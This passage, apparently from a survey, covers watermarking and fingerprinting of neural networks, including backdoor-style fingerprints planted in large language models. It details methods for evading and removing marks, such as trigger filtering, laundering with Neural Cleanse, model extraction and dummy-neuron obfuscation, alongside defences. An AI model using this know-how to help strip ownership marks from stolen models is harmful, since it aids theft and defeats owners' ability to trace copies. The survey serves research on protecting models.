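A service can also return only the winning class, which defeats any mark that the owner reads from the class probabilities, such as the serial numbers of Xu, Yuan and Li. Customers can then no longer see how confident the network is. Most trigger-set marks survive, because the owner compares only the labels. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* describes a recent test that needs only labels.

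The thief can make the labels coarser. If a service answers only "vehicle" or "animal" where the network distinguishes ten classes, an innocent service will match each planted answer about half the time instead of a tenth of the time. The owner then needs about 3.3 times as many matching triggers for equally strong evidence. Coarser labels hurt the thief more than the owner, since customers who want to tell a truck from a ship will use another service.

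A thief might instead rename the classes or use the network's output inside another product. Li and colleagues point out that the owner can then check which triggers receive the same answer as each other. This pattern does not change when the classes are renamed, though it carries less information than the labels. The pattern is lost if the product's visible output hardly depends on the network's answer.

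### Finding out whether a network is marked

All these attacks have drawbacks for the thief, so it helps to know first whether the network is watermarked. Shafieinejad and colleagues showed that a thief with access to the weights can sometimes detect a watermark without knowing any of its triggers. Their property inference attack relies on the traces that watermarking leaves throughout a network.

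Researchers trained many digit classifiers, some with a watermark and some without. From each one they recorded the weights and biases of the first layer (biases are constants that a layer adds to its results) and the average activations of every layer on ordinary pictures. They then trained a small two-layer network on these records to tell the marked classifiers from the unmarked ones. When the mark was a logo on the triggers, the network sorted 33 new classifiers without a mistake after training on 294. For a mark that used noise, 113 classifiers were enough.

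A thief who can test for a mark can tell which stolen networks need a filter or a removal attack, and when a removal attack has succeeded. Without the test, the thief has to guess when to stop the attack, and may leave the mark readable or damage the network unnecessarily. Shafieinejad and colleagues also suggest that somebody could offer the test to thieves as a service.

The attack takes a long time for anything larger than a digit classifier. The marked digit classifiers took about three minutes each to train, so training 294 would take roughly 15 hours. The CIFAR-10 networks took about two to three hours each, so 294 would take three to five weeks. A thief who can train hundreds of accurate networks for a task has little need to steal one. If a company openly marks every copy it sells, the thief already knows about the mark and would need to find out where it is.

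Finding where the mark is can be harder. *MeMark* (2026) watermarks spiking neural networks, whose units build up a charge and fire when it reaches a threshold. The mark is in the charges. A search for unusual units among 32,768 candidates did not reliably identify the ones that carried it. An outlier detector did flag the owner's test input, but it also flagged that input when the network was unmarked, so it could not reveal whether a network carried the mark. Recognising the input would still be enough for a thief who only wants to block the test.

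The main defence against property inference is to train the marked network so that its weights don't reveal that it is marked. *RIGA* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) trains a second network to tell the marked network's weights from those of unmarked networks, while training the marked network to fool it. Wang and Kerschbaum tested this on three kinds of mark that require white-box reading, including the hidden-layer mark of DeepSigns. An attacker's classifier recognised marked networks with over 90% accuracy without this training, but rarely exceeded 60% with it, where guessing would give 50%. The attacker in these tests was unrealistically strong, knowing both the training data and which layer carried the mark.

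To hide a watermark, the owner needs a set of unmarked networks for the marked one to imitate. Wang and Kerschbaum trained 500 for each task. The owner could reuse the same set for every customer's copy, but most companies could not train even a few dozen extra versions of a large network. Wang and Kerschbaum also did not test trigger-set marks, the kind an owner can read through a service.

### When the owner cannot run the test

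Better triggers do not help the owner if the thief screens clients instead of inputs. The thief's service can accept only customers it knows, limit how many queries a new account may send, or close accounts that behave oddly. Query limits matter most when another attack has already suppressed most of the planted answers. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) calculates that if only 10% of triggers still work, an owner needs 7,730 queries for a test with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 and a 1% chance of missing a marked network. That figure is for a standard t-test, and an owner could need far fewer queries if the planted answers are very unlikely to occur by chance.

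The owner can spread the queries over several accounts or ask an existing customer of the service to send them. Neither is possible when a company uses a stolen network only internally, for example to sort its photographs or inspect parts in its factory, because nobody outside the company can send the network an input. The owner may never learn that the copy exists. Even if an employee reports it, the owner needs the company's cooperation or a court order to test it.

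## Can the test inputs be made to look like ordinary ones?

To detect triggers, a filter needs some feature that they have and customers' inputs lack. The owner can try to avoid any such feature, as Namba and Sakuma did by giving wrong labels to unaltered training pictures. But the answer to a trigger must also help show whose network produced it. Every competent sentiment classifier will call an ordinary, plainly positive film review positive, so that answer can't identify the network. The owner needs inputs ordinary enough to pass the filter but unusual enough that an unmarked network would not give the planted answer.

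The marked network itself makes the triggers harder to disguise. It responds to them differently, so something inside it must distinguish them from other inputs, and the thief has that network. If the network has learned a general rule, such as "a yellow square means truck", a filter can learn the rule too. If it has memorised each trigger separately, a filter has no rule to learn, but the network may reveal the triggers by giving its memorised answers with unusually high confidence.

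An owner can change a picture's pixels too slightly for anyone to see, but text is harder to mark discreetly because changing even one word alters the sentence. The first attempts with text, from 2021 to 2023, used classifiers that are tiny by current standards.

### TADW's neutral texts

In 2022, Dong and colleagues published TADW, a scheme for text classifiers that tries to conceal the triggers and give each marked network its own serial number. They report that marking reduced accuracy by less than 0.5% on two datasets and three kinds of network.

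*DeepHider* (Dai, Mao and colleagues, 2022) describes how TADW makes its triggers. TADW collects neutral texts from the internet that are unrelated to the classifier's task, keeps those closest to the classifier's decision boundary, and assigns a serial number. For a classifier of film reviews, such a text might be a paragraph about train timetables, which is neither positive nor negative. As with Leroux and colleagues' blended pictures, a small change to the network can move the text to either side of the boundary, so different copies can answer differently. Dai and colleagues do not explain how TADW turns answers into a serial number, but they warn that a filter would cause bit errors, which suggests that the answers carry the bits.

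These texts contain no odd words or broken grammar, but they are off topic. Dai and colleagues object that a person could easily spot them and block the test. They did not include TADW in their filter experiments, so they have not tested this objection. It is still plausible, because a thief who knows the method can collect neutral texts in the same way and train a filter to separate them from film reviews. Sorting texts by topic is easy for a classifier.

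The thief may not need to recognise the triggers. Deleting a word or two with a filter can push a trigger text close to the decision boundary across it, much as random noise flipped the bits of Leroux and colleagues' mark.

Each trigger near the boundary is also weak evidence on its own. If an unmarked two-class network is equally likely to give either answer, it matches each planted answer half the time. The owner then needs 20 matching answers in a row to reduce the probability of a chance match to one in a million, and more if the answers must also distinguish between customers.

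### Swapping words, or changing only the label

Yadollahi, Shoeleh and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Black-box Watermarking for Deep Neural Network using Inverse Document Frequency*, made triggers by exchanging words between texts of different classes. They scored each word w in a document D by

S = tf × log(N/df),

where tf is how often w occurs in D, df is the number of documents that contain w, and N is the number of documents altogether. A word that appears in most documents gets a score near zero. The owner takes a positive and a negative review, exchanges the 80 lowest-scoring words of each, swaps the two labels, and trains the network on the results.

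The marked film-review classifier gave the planted label for 98% of the triggers, compared with 10.5% for an unmarked one. For a spam detector, the figures were 88.3% and 12.8%. Marking lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on reviews and 0.8 on spam. When the highest-scoring words were exchanged instead, the marked networks gave the planted label only about 54% of the time.

Yadollahi and colleagues did not test the triggers against a filter. The reviews averaged 231 words, so few people would mistake a text with 80 words exchanged for a real review. The method also removes capital letters, punctuation and common words such as "the" before exchanging words.

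Dai and colleagues used unaltered training texts as test inputs and changed only their labels. They ran each text through an unmarked network and assigned it the label that the network considered least likely. On film reviews, three unmarked classifiers matched 8 to 10% of these labels, which is about how often they misjudge reviews in general. With only two classes, every misjudged test input counts as a match. On news articles in four classes, the rate was 1 to 3%. The marked networks matched every label.

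Each match is therefore much stronger evidence than a match on a trigger near the boundary. At a 10% false match rate, six matches are about as unlikely to happen by chance as guessing 20 coin flips correctly, if the network's mistakes on different triggers are independent. But the least likely label is the same for every customer's copy, so to trace a leak, the owner would have to give each copy its own set of texts, which takes many more queries. TADW's triggers are weaker evidence, but the same ones can be used for every copy.

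### Whether the filter knew what to look for

Dai and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger against ONION, a filter that detects words that make a sentence less fluent. ONION measures fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. It calculates the perplexity p₀ of the whole text and the perplexity pᵢ with word i left out. If p₀ − pᵢ exceeds a threshold, ONION deletes word i before passing the text to the classifier.

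The table shows the share of 100 triggers that still produced the planted answer after filtering. Before filtering, all of them did.

| Trigger | Film reviews | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare words inserted | 18% | 28% |
| Neutral sentence inserted | 64% | 81% |
| Neutral sentence inserted, with extra training against false alarms | 57% | 86% |
| Low-scoring words exchanged (Yadollahi and colleagues) | 83% | 73% |
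| Unaltered text, least likely label (Dai and colleagues) | 95% | 88% |

The exchanged words did better against ONION than their clumsiness would suggest, probably because ONION scores one word at a time. Deleting a single rare word can remove the whole trigger, but deleting one word out of 80 changes little.

ONION searches for odd words and was not adapted to Dai and colleagues' scheme, whose triggers contain none, so the scheme was almost certain to do well against it. A filter that could detect unaltered texts used as triggers would have to check whether their labels are right, for example by using a second classifier, as in Puah and colleagues' demanding attack on pictures with random labels. For film reviews, the thief could now use almost any language model for this check, but would then have little need for the stolen classifier.

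Even the unadapted ONION filter reduced the service's accuracy by 2.3 to 4.2 percentage points on ordinary film reviews and by 0.8 to 2.4 points on tweets.

### Words chosen by a signature

An owner may also want triggers that only they could have chosen, to rule out forged claims. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *PLMmark*, derive the trigger words from a digital signature. The owner signs a message stating their identity, then computes a chain of hashes:

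h₁ = hash(signature), h₂ = hash(h₁), and so on.

Dividing each hash by the size of the language model's vocabulary leaves a remainder, which gives the position of a trigger word in the vocabulary list. The main experiments used six such words.

PLMmark is for pre-trained models such as BERT, which customers fine-tune for their own classification tasks. The owner does not know those tasks in advance, so cannot plant a particular label. Instead, the owner trains the model to group its internal representations of texts containing a given trigger word, away from those of ordinary texts and texts with other trigger words. Whatever classifier the customer adds will tend to give all texts with that word the same label. To test a suspect classifier, the examiner sends the trigger word alone and notes the label, then inserts the word into texts from other classes and counts how often the classifier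 switches to that label.

With BERT, the answer switched for 92% to almost 100% of texts on five tasks. With RoBERTa, a similar model, the range was 68% to almost 100%. Classifiers fine-tuned from the marked models were at most 1.8 points less accurate than those fine-tuned from unmarked ones.

A hash selects words without regard to the surrounding text. In the experiments, the owner inserted the same word five times at random positions, even though the sentences in one collection of film reviews averaged fewer than ten words. A filter for repeated or misplaced words would catch these triggers easily, but Li and colleagues did not test one. Inserting the word once would be less conspicuous. This worked almost as well on the film reviews, but on news articles the match rate fell from 92% to 74%.

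Unsuitable words can also confuse an unmarked network. Unmarked classifiers switched to the expected label for only 1% of texts in spam detection, but for 40% in offensive language detection. Li and colleagues suspect that words so foreign to the text cause ordinary mistakes. They recommend measuring the rate on unmarked networks for each task and requiring a suspected copy's rate to exceed it by 50 percentage points.

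The signed message could name a customer as well as the owner, which would give every copy its own trigger words. In tests with a wrong signature, a marked network matched the wrong words 3% of the time on spam but 43% of the time on offensive language. The correct signature matched over 98% of the time on both. These results suggest that an owner could tell two customers apart, but would need to test many texts to compare thousands.

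In *Watermarking PLMs on Classification Tasks by Combining Contrastive Learning with Weight Perturbation*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) use a rare, meaningless word such as "cf" as the trigger. They send the model one batch of texts with the word and one without, then apply a chi-square test, which measures how unlikely the difference between the two sets of labels would be if the word had no effect. On film reviews, marked models scored between 93 and 100, and unmarked ones scored at or near zero. But on news articles, five unmarked models had average scores of 32 to 54.

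This undermines the assumption that a meaningless word will not affect an unmarked network. With enough texts, a chi-square test will also detect an effect too small to matter in practice, so the owner needs to know how large the difference is as well as how certain. ONION is best at removing triggers like "cf".

### A logo nobody can see

An owner can hide more in a picture. In *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You*, Li and colleagues trained a small network, the encoder, to add the owner's logo to an ordinary picture without visibly changing it. They called this a blind watermark because people cannot see it.

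The encoder trains alongside two other networks. A discriminator learns to distinguish the encoder's pictures from real ones, as in a GAN, and the classifier being watermarked learns to give the encoder's pictures planted labels. The encoder's loss is a weighted sum of four terms: how much the pixels changed (weight 3), how much the visual structure changed (5), how well the discriminator recognised the picture (0.1), and how far the classifier was from giving the planted label (0.01). The first three terms make the trigger harder to see, and the last keeps it distinct enough for the classifier to recognise.

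Li and colleagues turned 1% of the training pictures into triggers and assigned them random labels. Across 15 image classifiers for digits and CIFAR-10, the marked networks returned the assigned label for over 90% of triggers, compared with 9 to 13% for unmarked networks.

In these tests, the simulated thief had 10% of the training data, made this scheme's triggers by the published method, and trained a detector on equal numbers of triggers and ordinary pictures. A simple three-layer detector had an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while the same kind of detector scored above 0.94 on older triggers such as logos and noise.

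A second detector started from the early layers of a trained image classifier, to simulate a thief who reuses the stolen network. Its AUC was 0.65 for the blind watermark and 0.98 for older triggers. The rise from 0.5 to 0.65 would be expected if the marked network has to recognise its own triggers, and a stronger detector might do better. At 0.65, though, a thief who wanted to block most of the triggers would have to give wrong answers to a large share of customers.

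These tests measured detection, but a thief could also clean every picture, as in Namba and Sakuma's attack, and might erase a faint logo without detecting it. That attack worked on some subtle changes but not on others.

To see whether someone could reproduce the triggers, Li and colleagues trained the same encoder and classifier five times from different random starting points. Each encoder's triggers worked well on the classifier trained with it and less well on the other four, though in one case the match was still 68%. An owner could give customers different marks this way, but would have to train each copy with its own encoder and check that no two were too similar.

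### Secret questions for language models

For a language model, a trigger is usually a secret question with a planted response, and researchers often call the mark a fingerprint. *MEraser* (2025) sorts these questions into those with rare words, those with fragments that the model hardly ever saw in training, and those made up of ordinary words. The paper describes a basic tension between stealth and reliable verification in all three kinds.

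Instructional Fingerprinting, an early scheme, does not disguise its test questions, which ask the model to decrypt a message and include a hint, in capital letters, that this is a fingerprint. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that an attack based on such keywords stopped every planted response from this scheme, but none from Chain & Hash or Implicit Fingerprint, which have no obvious keywords. Implicit Fingerprint hides the ownership information in a response that reads like a normal answer.

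Other schemes use a computer search to find a string of text that makes the model produce a chosen response. The search cares only about the response, so the strings tend to be a jumble of word fragments from several languages. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* tested whether a small language model could pick them out by their log-perplexity,

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and p is the probability the small model gives to each token after the ones before it. A model with about a billion parameters separated 128 such strings from real users' messages almost perfectly. Refusing to answer the suspicious ones therefore costs an honest user almost nothing.

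*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, which gives each copy a random selection from a pool of secret queries, makes those queries look ordinary by using natural questions with plausible but improbable answers. *CTCC* (2025) spreads the trigger over several turns of a conversation, so no single message has to look strange. A filter that judges messages one by one could miss the trigger, so the thief would have to examine whole conversations.

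### Watching the answers instead

Even when a test question looks ordinary, the planted answer can expose it, because a model usually gives a memorised response a far higher probability than an ordinary answer. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* describes an attack in which the service checks the first few words of a reply for unusually high probabilities and, if it finds them, steers the model away from the word it was about to produce.

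The owner can respond by accepting looser matches. Against a simple version of the attack on Instructional Fingerprinting, 80% of tests failed when the reply had to begin with the planted text, but only 38% failed when the owner accepted a keyword anywhere in the reply. A stronger version, which also blocks similar words and looks ahead for the keyword, left only 12.5% of the planted responses detectable under the looser rule. Looser matching also makes a model that isn't a copy more likely to match by chance.

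Blocking words in every reply damages short factual answers most, because a model also assigns very high probability to correct answers such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Blocking only words with unusually high probability recovered most of the lost quality. On models with 16 instructional fingerprints, the best attack stopped all of them and reduced average performance on four benchmarks by less than 5%.

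The table gives the share of the owner's test questions that failed under the most successful attack on seven of the ten schemes tested.

| Scheme | What the attack exploits | Tests that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Strange questions, fixed and overconfident answers | 100% |
| Chain & Hash | Fixed and overconfident answers | 100% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | Fixed and overconfident answers | 100% |
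| Scalable Fingerprinting | Fixed and overconfident answers, which share statistical patterns | 100% |
| EditMF | Fixed answers | 94% |
| RoFL | Strange questions | 100% |
| Domain-specific watermark | Statistical patterns in the answers | 65% |

These experiments used models of about one billion and eight billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The thief knew how each scheme worked but not the owner's secret choices, and had no other model of equal quality.

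If the owner trains the planted answers less thoroughly, the model will be less certain of them and they will stand out less. But later fine-tuning then erases them more easily.

The domain-specific watermark held up best, and its test questions need no disguise. The owner picks a subject, such as medicine, and trains the model to favour certain secret word pairs when answering questions about it. Any medical question can then serve as a test. The owner counts the favoured pairs in the answers, rather than looking for a fixed response, and calculates the probability of seeing that many by chance.

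However, the preference also appears in texts on other subjects. When researchers prompted the marked model with single common English words, about 35% of the texts showed the pattern at a level that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The thief can work out many of the favoured pairs by comparing the model's word probabilities with those of another model, and then suppress them. Even so, about a third of the tests succeeded, and an owner who can use ordinary questions can send a great many. To trace copies, the owner would need a different set of favoured pairs for each customer.

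Fu and colleagues gave the thief two other models to run beside the stolen one. In their token filter, each of the three models lists its 20 most likely next tokens. The filter normally keeps only tokens that appear on at least two lists, averages their probabilities, and outputs the most likely one. A planted word usually appears on only one list, so the filter drops it. This stopped every planted response from Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and Implicit Fingerprint in tests that used six different models as the stolen one. On six benchmarks, the three models together did at least as well as the best of them alone.

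The second method has each model write a complete answer, then vote for whichever of the other models' answers is most predictable to it. This stopped 98% of the instructional fingerprints and all of Chain & Hash's, but only 78% of the implicit ones, whose planted responses read more like normal text. With one older model, it stopped only half of the implicit fingerprints, so disguising the answer helps against this method.

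Neither method examines the question, so hiding the trigger cannot prevent either of them. However, the two helpers in the experiments were free models about as large as the stolen one, and a company that steals a model because nothing comparable is available would have no such helpers. Several customers of the same owner could combine their copies instead, but the token filter should then let through any planted answer that two of the copies share, and Chain & Hash ensures that every pair of copies shares some.

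## Can the watermark be removed from the network?

A thief who filters the owner's queries must keep filtering for as long as the service runs, and the mark is still there if a court orders an inspection. Removing the mark would solve both problems, but it is worthwhile only if the network stays accurate enough to be useful and the attack costs less than training a new network. Most removal experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and used small image classifiers.

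### Why trigger-set marks are easy to lose

Shafieinejad and colleagues describe triggers as outliers that have little in common with the network's ordinary inputs. The network's main task doesn't depend on the memorised answers to the triggers, so a thief can disturb those answers without much change to its answers to ordinary inputs.

Yang and colleagues studied a small image classifier whose triggers were abstract pictures, as in the scheme of Adi and colleagues. They found that triggers and ordinary pictures activated different parts of the network, so further training on ordinary pictures does nothing to maintain the parts that hold the mark. Because the mark uses the network's spare capacity, it is easy for a thief to remove as well as for an owner to add.

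Damage to the watermark affects tracing before it affects proof of ownership. If half the planted answers survive, the owner can usually still show that the network is a copy, but a copy ID with half its bits flipped is useless. Leroux and colleagues lost up to 10 of 30 bits when they reset and retrained a network's last layer.

### Pruning, fine-tuning and overwriting

Pruning requires access to the weights but no data and very little computing power, and it works poorly. *Neural Network Laundering*, by Aiken, Kim and Woo, quotes tests by Zhang, Gu and colleagues for comparison. In those tests, a digit classifier still gave the planted answer to 99.95% of logo triggers after 90% pruning. On CIFAR-10, the same amount of pruning lowered this rate to 65% for a noise watermark, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 59%.

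Fine-tuning also takes data and some computing power. Its effect depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Adi and colleagues reported that their marks survived fine-tuning. Shafieinejad and colleagues cite researchers who later removed such marks by fine-tuning and argued that the earlier tests had used too low a learning rate.

Shafieinejad and colleagues developed a faster version with two stages. The first adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

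E = E₀ + λ Σ w²

Training then shrinks any weight that does not do enough to reduce E₀, the loss on ordinary pictures. If the network had to overfit to memorise the triggers, this should undo the overfitting, and in the experiments it removed the mark. It also lowered accuracy, so the second stage fine-tunes the network on ordinary pictures. The thief doesn't need correct labels for these pictures, because the marked network can label them.

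| Network and triggers | Time to train the marked network | Time to remove the mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 166 minutes | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 178 minutes | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, abstract pictures | 112 minutes | 33 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, abstract pictures | 203 minutes | 10 minutes |

According to the paper, this attack does not affect accuracy. But the times in the table are how long it took to match the network's accuracy after a slower attack, which on CIFAR-10 was 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points below that of the marked network. More fine-tuning recovers some of the difference.

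In an overwriting attack, the thief trains a new mark into the network, hoping to displace the old one. *On Function-Coupled Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares overwriting with other changes to CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table gives the share of planted answers that survived each change. All four marks started at 100%.

| Mark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning for a new task | Pruning 80% of weights | Overwriting |
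| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 89% | 70% | 89% | 85% |
| Adi and colleagues | 84% | 41% | 75% | 82% |
| Namba and Sakuma | 82% | 38% | 84% | 83% |
| Frontier stitching (slightly altered pictures near the decision boundary) | 43% | 30% | 84% | 68% |

Even the lowest figure, 30%, is three times what random labels would produce with ten classes, so these marks would still be good evidence of ownership, even in a comparison by researchers who were promoting a rival method. But the attacks were mild. Wen and colleagues used only 1,000 to 2,000 pictures for fine-tuning, and they used low learning rates for the new task and for overwriting, the same weakness critics had found in the earlier tests. Overwriting also leaves a network with two marks, which gives the thief a competing claim of ownership.

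### Laundering

A thief can do better by first finding out what the mark responds to. Aiken and colleagues called their version of this "laundering". It starts with a method, Neural Cleanse, that other researchers had designed for victims of backdoor attacks. For each class y, the method looks for the smallest patch that makes the network put any picture in that class. If Δ is the patch's pattern and m says how strongly it covers each pixel, the patched picture is

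x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ,

and the search minimises ℓ(y, F(x′)) + λ|m|, where ℓ is the usual loss and |m| is the patch's size. Turning pictures of cats into "truck" normally takes a large patch. If a small yellow square is enough, the network has probably learned a shortcut.

Laundering then compares the network's activations on patched and unpatched pictures, resets the units that respond mainly to the patch, and retrains the network on both kinds of picture with correct labels. The retraining repairs the damage from the reset and teaches the network to ignore the patch.

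The table shows results for CIFAR-10 after one round. The last column gives the rate at which an unmarked network matched the planted labels.

| Triggers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Planted answers left | Unmarked network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logo | 90.2% | 87.7% | 1.4% | 5% |
| Noise | 89.0% | 84.1% | 0.5% | 4% |
| Pictures from another collection, all with one label | 89.8% | 85.3% | 16% | 52% |
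| Abstract pictures, mark added to a finished network | 91.6% | 88.3% | 7% | 12% |
| Abstract pictures, mark included from the start | 91.9% | 84.7% | 7% | 12% |

In every case, the laundered network matched fewer labels than the unmarked one. The thief had only 0.6% as many pictures as the original training set, or a few dozen per class, for the first three marks, and 10.8% for the abstract pictures, which have no common patch to find.

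Removing the last mark lowered accuracy by seven points, about twice as much as removing the mark that the owner had added afterwards. An owner with many customers would have to use the kind added afterwards.

Laundering failed on CIFAR-10 with only one picture per class. Repeating it more than about three times mostly reduced accuracy further without removing more of the mark, and a thief who doesn't know the triggers cannot tell when to stop.

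### Training a replacement

Model extraction doesn't require the weights at all, only the marked network's answers to many ordinary inputs, which don't include the triggers.

Shafieinejad and colleagues copied a CIFAR-100 classifier this way with 50,000 queries, using only the top label for each. The copy was 1.2 points less accurate and gave 1% of the planted answers, the rate expected by chance with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, copies were 2.4 to 3.7 points less accurate and gave 3 to 20% of the planted answers. Copies of more accurate marked networks picked up less of the mark.

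The 20% figure was for abstract pictures. If an owner tests 100 such triggers with random labels, an unrelated ten-class network will match at least 20 of them about once in 500 tests. A match of 20 is therefore fairly good evidence against one suspected customer. But if the owner tests separate trigger sets for a thousand customers, about two innocent customers' sets should match that well by chance.

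Extraction saves the thief work in labelling the data, but little computing power. The CIFAR-10 copies took 158 to 244 minutes to train, compared with 112 to 178 for the marked networks. The simulated thief had unusually suitable pictures. For digits and CIFAR-10, the researchers split the standard training set equally between the owner and the thief, and for CIFAR-100 they let the owner's and thief's pictures overlap.

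DAWN counters extraction by putting errors in the network's answers, but it works only while the owner runs the service. A customer who has a copy of the network can query it privately, as often as they like, and get answers that DAWN hasn't altered.

### What the systematic tests found

Most watermark inventors tested their own schemes and reported that the marks survived. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) argued that two flaws made these results unreliable.

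One problem was that researchers chose which attacks to test. Lee and colleagues listed six that already existed when the schemes came out: fine-tuning, pruning, extraction, query-time evasion, adding a rival mark, and inventing fake triggers. Of the 11 schemes they examined, ten had been tested against at most three of these attacks, and one against none. Only one had been tested against extraction. The schemes were also impossible to compare because researchers had tested them against different attacks.

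The other flaw was that nobody had tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the scheme works and adjusts the attack to it. Lee and colleagues assumed a thief who knew how the owner made triggers but didn't have the triggers, the pictures used to make them, or any of the training data. The thief did have half of the test set, about 5,000 pictures for CIFAR-10.

Each of the 11 schemes failed against at least two of the ordinary attacks. All 11 failed against evasion, the addition of a rival mark, and adaptive attacks. The schemes included those of Adi and colleagues and of Namba and Sakuma, the trigger-set version of DeepSigns, and the blind watermark with the invisible logo.

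In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) tested a different set of 11 schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They surveyed 29 attacks, including some methods that people use for other purposes, such as compressing a network, and that nobody had tried against watermarks.

Each test was a game in which the owner chose the watermark's settings and the thief chose the attack's, each making the best choice against the other. A scheme counted as robust only if some choice of watermark settings withstood every attack. This is fairer than attacking a scheme at its default settings, since an owner might accept lower accuracy for a stronger watermark.

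Every scheme failed, including the static mark of 2017, DeepSigns, DeepMarks, BlackMarks and DAWN. No single attack removed every mark, which helps to explain why so many inventors could report success. But Lukas and colleagues found combinations of attacks that removed all the marks and left the networks with high accuracy, and a thief could combine attacks too.

### Hiding a mark by adding units

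Marks in weights and activations, which an owner needs access to the network's internals to read, have generally survived fine-tuning and pruning better than trigger-set marks. But *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a thief can make these marks unreadable without any data, training or loss of accuracy.

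The attack adds dummy neurons, which change the network's structure but not its answers. Suppose a neuron produces the value a, and the next layer multiplies it by 0.6. The thief can replace that neuron with two copies whose values the next layer multiplies by 0.2 and 0.4. Since 0.2a + 0.4a = 0.6a, the next layer receives the same total. The thief can also add a pair of neurons whose contributions cancel, such as +a and −a. In many networks, the thief can then reorder the neurons and rescale them, for example by doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it.

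To read the watermark, the owner needs a certain number of values in a certain order. If a layer marked by DeepSigns grows from 512 units to 530, the owner's secret matrix no longer fits. Even after Yan and colleagues added a step to handle the mismatch, 47.6% of the DeepSigns bits were wrong, while the network's accuracy was unchanged at 89.94%. Adding fewer than 5% extra units made more than half the bits of the 2017 static mark wrong. The attack disabled all nine white-box schemes that Yan and colleagues tried.

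The attack leaves all of the network's answers unchanged, so it cannot affect a mark that the owner reads from them. The usual plan is to prove ownership with a trigger set and then read the copy ID from the network's internals. After this attack, the first step would still work, but the second would fail.

Yan and colleagues also tested a defence that merges neurons whose incoming weights are proportional to each other. This removed the dummy neurons, but over half of the watermark bits were still wrong in all nine schemes, because the owner didn't know how the thief had rescaled the remaining neurons. They expected that an owner could recover the neurons' order and scale by comparing the stolen network with the original marked one. In tracing, the owner will normally have a suitable original, since all the copies come from one network and differ only slightly.

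*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents CANON, a method that reverses the attack without the original network. CANON runs a small set of inputs through the altered network to find units that always output zero, cancel each other or produce proportional values. It merges or removes these units, then adjusts every later layer that uses their output. CANON can find the extra units because the thief has to make them balance everywhere their output goes to keep the network's answers unchanged.

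CANON made every mark in the tests readable again, with no loss of accuracy, even when the thief had combined several kinds of dummy neuron. The tests covered modern convolutional networks, in which layers branch and rejoin. The result may not extend to large language models, because CANON does not carry its corrections across attention layers, a basic component of those models. CANON also relies on exact relationships between units, which further training by the thief would presumably make inexact. White-box marks are safer than they looked in 2023, but a thief can still combine dummy neurons with an attack that slightly changes the network's answers.

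### Building triggers from what the network needs

If watermarks are fragile because they are separate from the network's task, an owner can try to make them depend on that task. Removing the watermark should then also damage the network. Wen and colleagues call this a function-coupled watermark.

They make each trigger from two ordinary training pictures of different classes, such as a car and a cat, and give it the label of a third class. In one version, the pictures sit in opposite corners of a larger white square. In the other, the owner blends them pixel by pixel:

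trigger = r × car + (1 − r) × cat, with r = 0.5 in the main tests.

The network can recognise the trigger using features it already needs to recognise cars and cats. Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures keeps those features in use, so it is less likely to erase the watermark.

The second part of the method is to switch off a random share p of the weights at each training step. If W is a layer's table of weights and M is a random table of zeros and ones, the layer computes

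y = g((W ⊙ M)x / (1 − p) + b),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, b is a list of constants and g is the layer's activation function. Dividing by 1 − p makes up for the missing weights. Training updates only the weights that are switched on. Because any weight may be missing at the next step, the network has to spread the mark over many of them, and pruning then has no small group to remove.

In the CIFAR-10 comparison, all the planted answers to both kinds of trigger survived after fine-tuning, after pruning 80% of the weights and after overwriting. After fine-tuning for a new task, 82% survived for the side-by-side pictures and 87% for the blends. After 90% pruning, at least 97% survived, but accuracy had fallen by more than 30 points on average. On a harder dataset with 200 classes, random masking raised the share of answers to side-by-side triggers that survived 80% pruning from under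 20% to over 90%.

Marking changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point on three collections. On the fourth, accuracy rose from 66% to nearly 70%, probably because random masking itself improves training. An unmarked network trained with masking would have been a better comparison.

Wen and colleagues did not test their watermark against model extraction or against attacks that reconstruct triggers, such as laundering. Their closest test to an adaptive attack was overwriting, in which the thief used the same method with other classes, but the learning rate was low. The new mark also worked perfectly, so the network ended up with two. They also trained a detector on the triggers. It caught nearly all the side-by-side pictures. It caught 77% of the blends, but also flagged 44% of ordinary pictures.

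### DeepTracer

Yang and colleagues designed DeepTracer mainly to survive extraction, so a copy trained on the network's answers to ordinary queries has to learn the watermark too.

1. Choose four source classes that represent the whole task. The owner averages an unmarked network's features for each class, sorts the averages into four clusters and takes the class nearest the centre of each. For CIFAR-10, these were airplane, cat, horse and truck.
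2. Join small pictures from the four classes into one trigger and give it the least likely label, which was frog.
3. Train the network on triggers and ordinary pictures with an extra loss that groups outputs by label.
4. Keep only the triggers that are most likely to work on an imitation.

The full loss in the third step is

L = L_task + L_mark + 0.01 L_intra + 3 L_inter.

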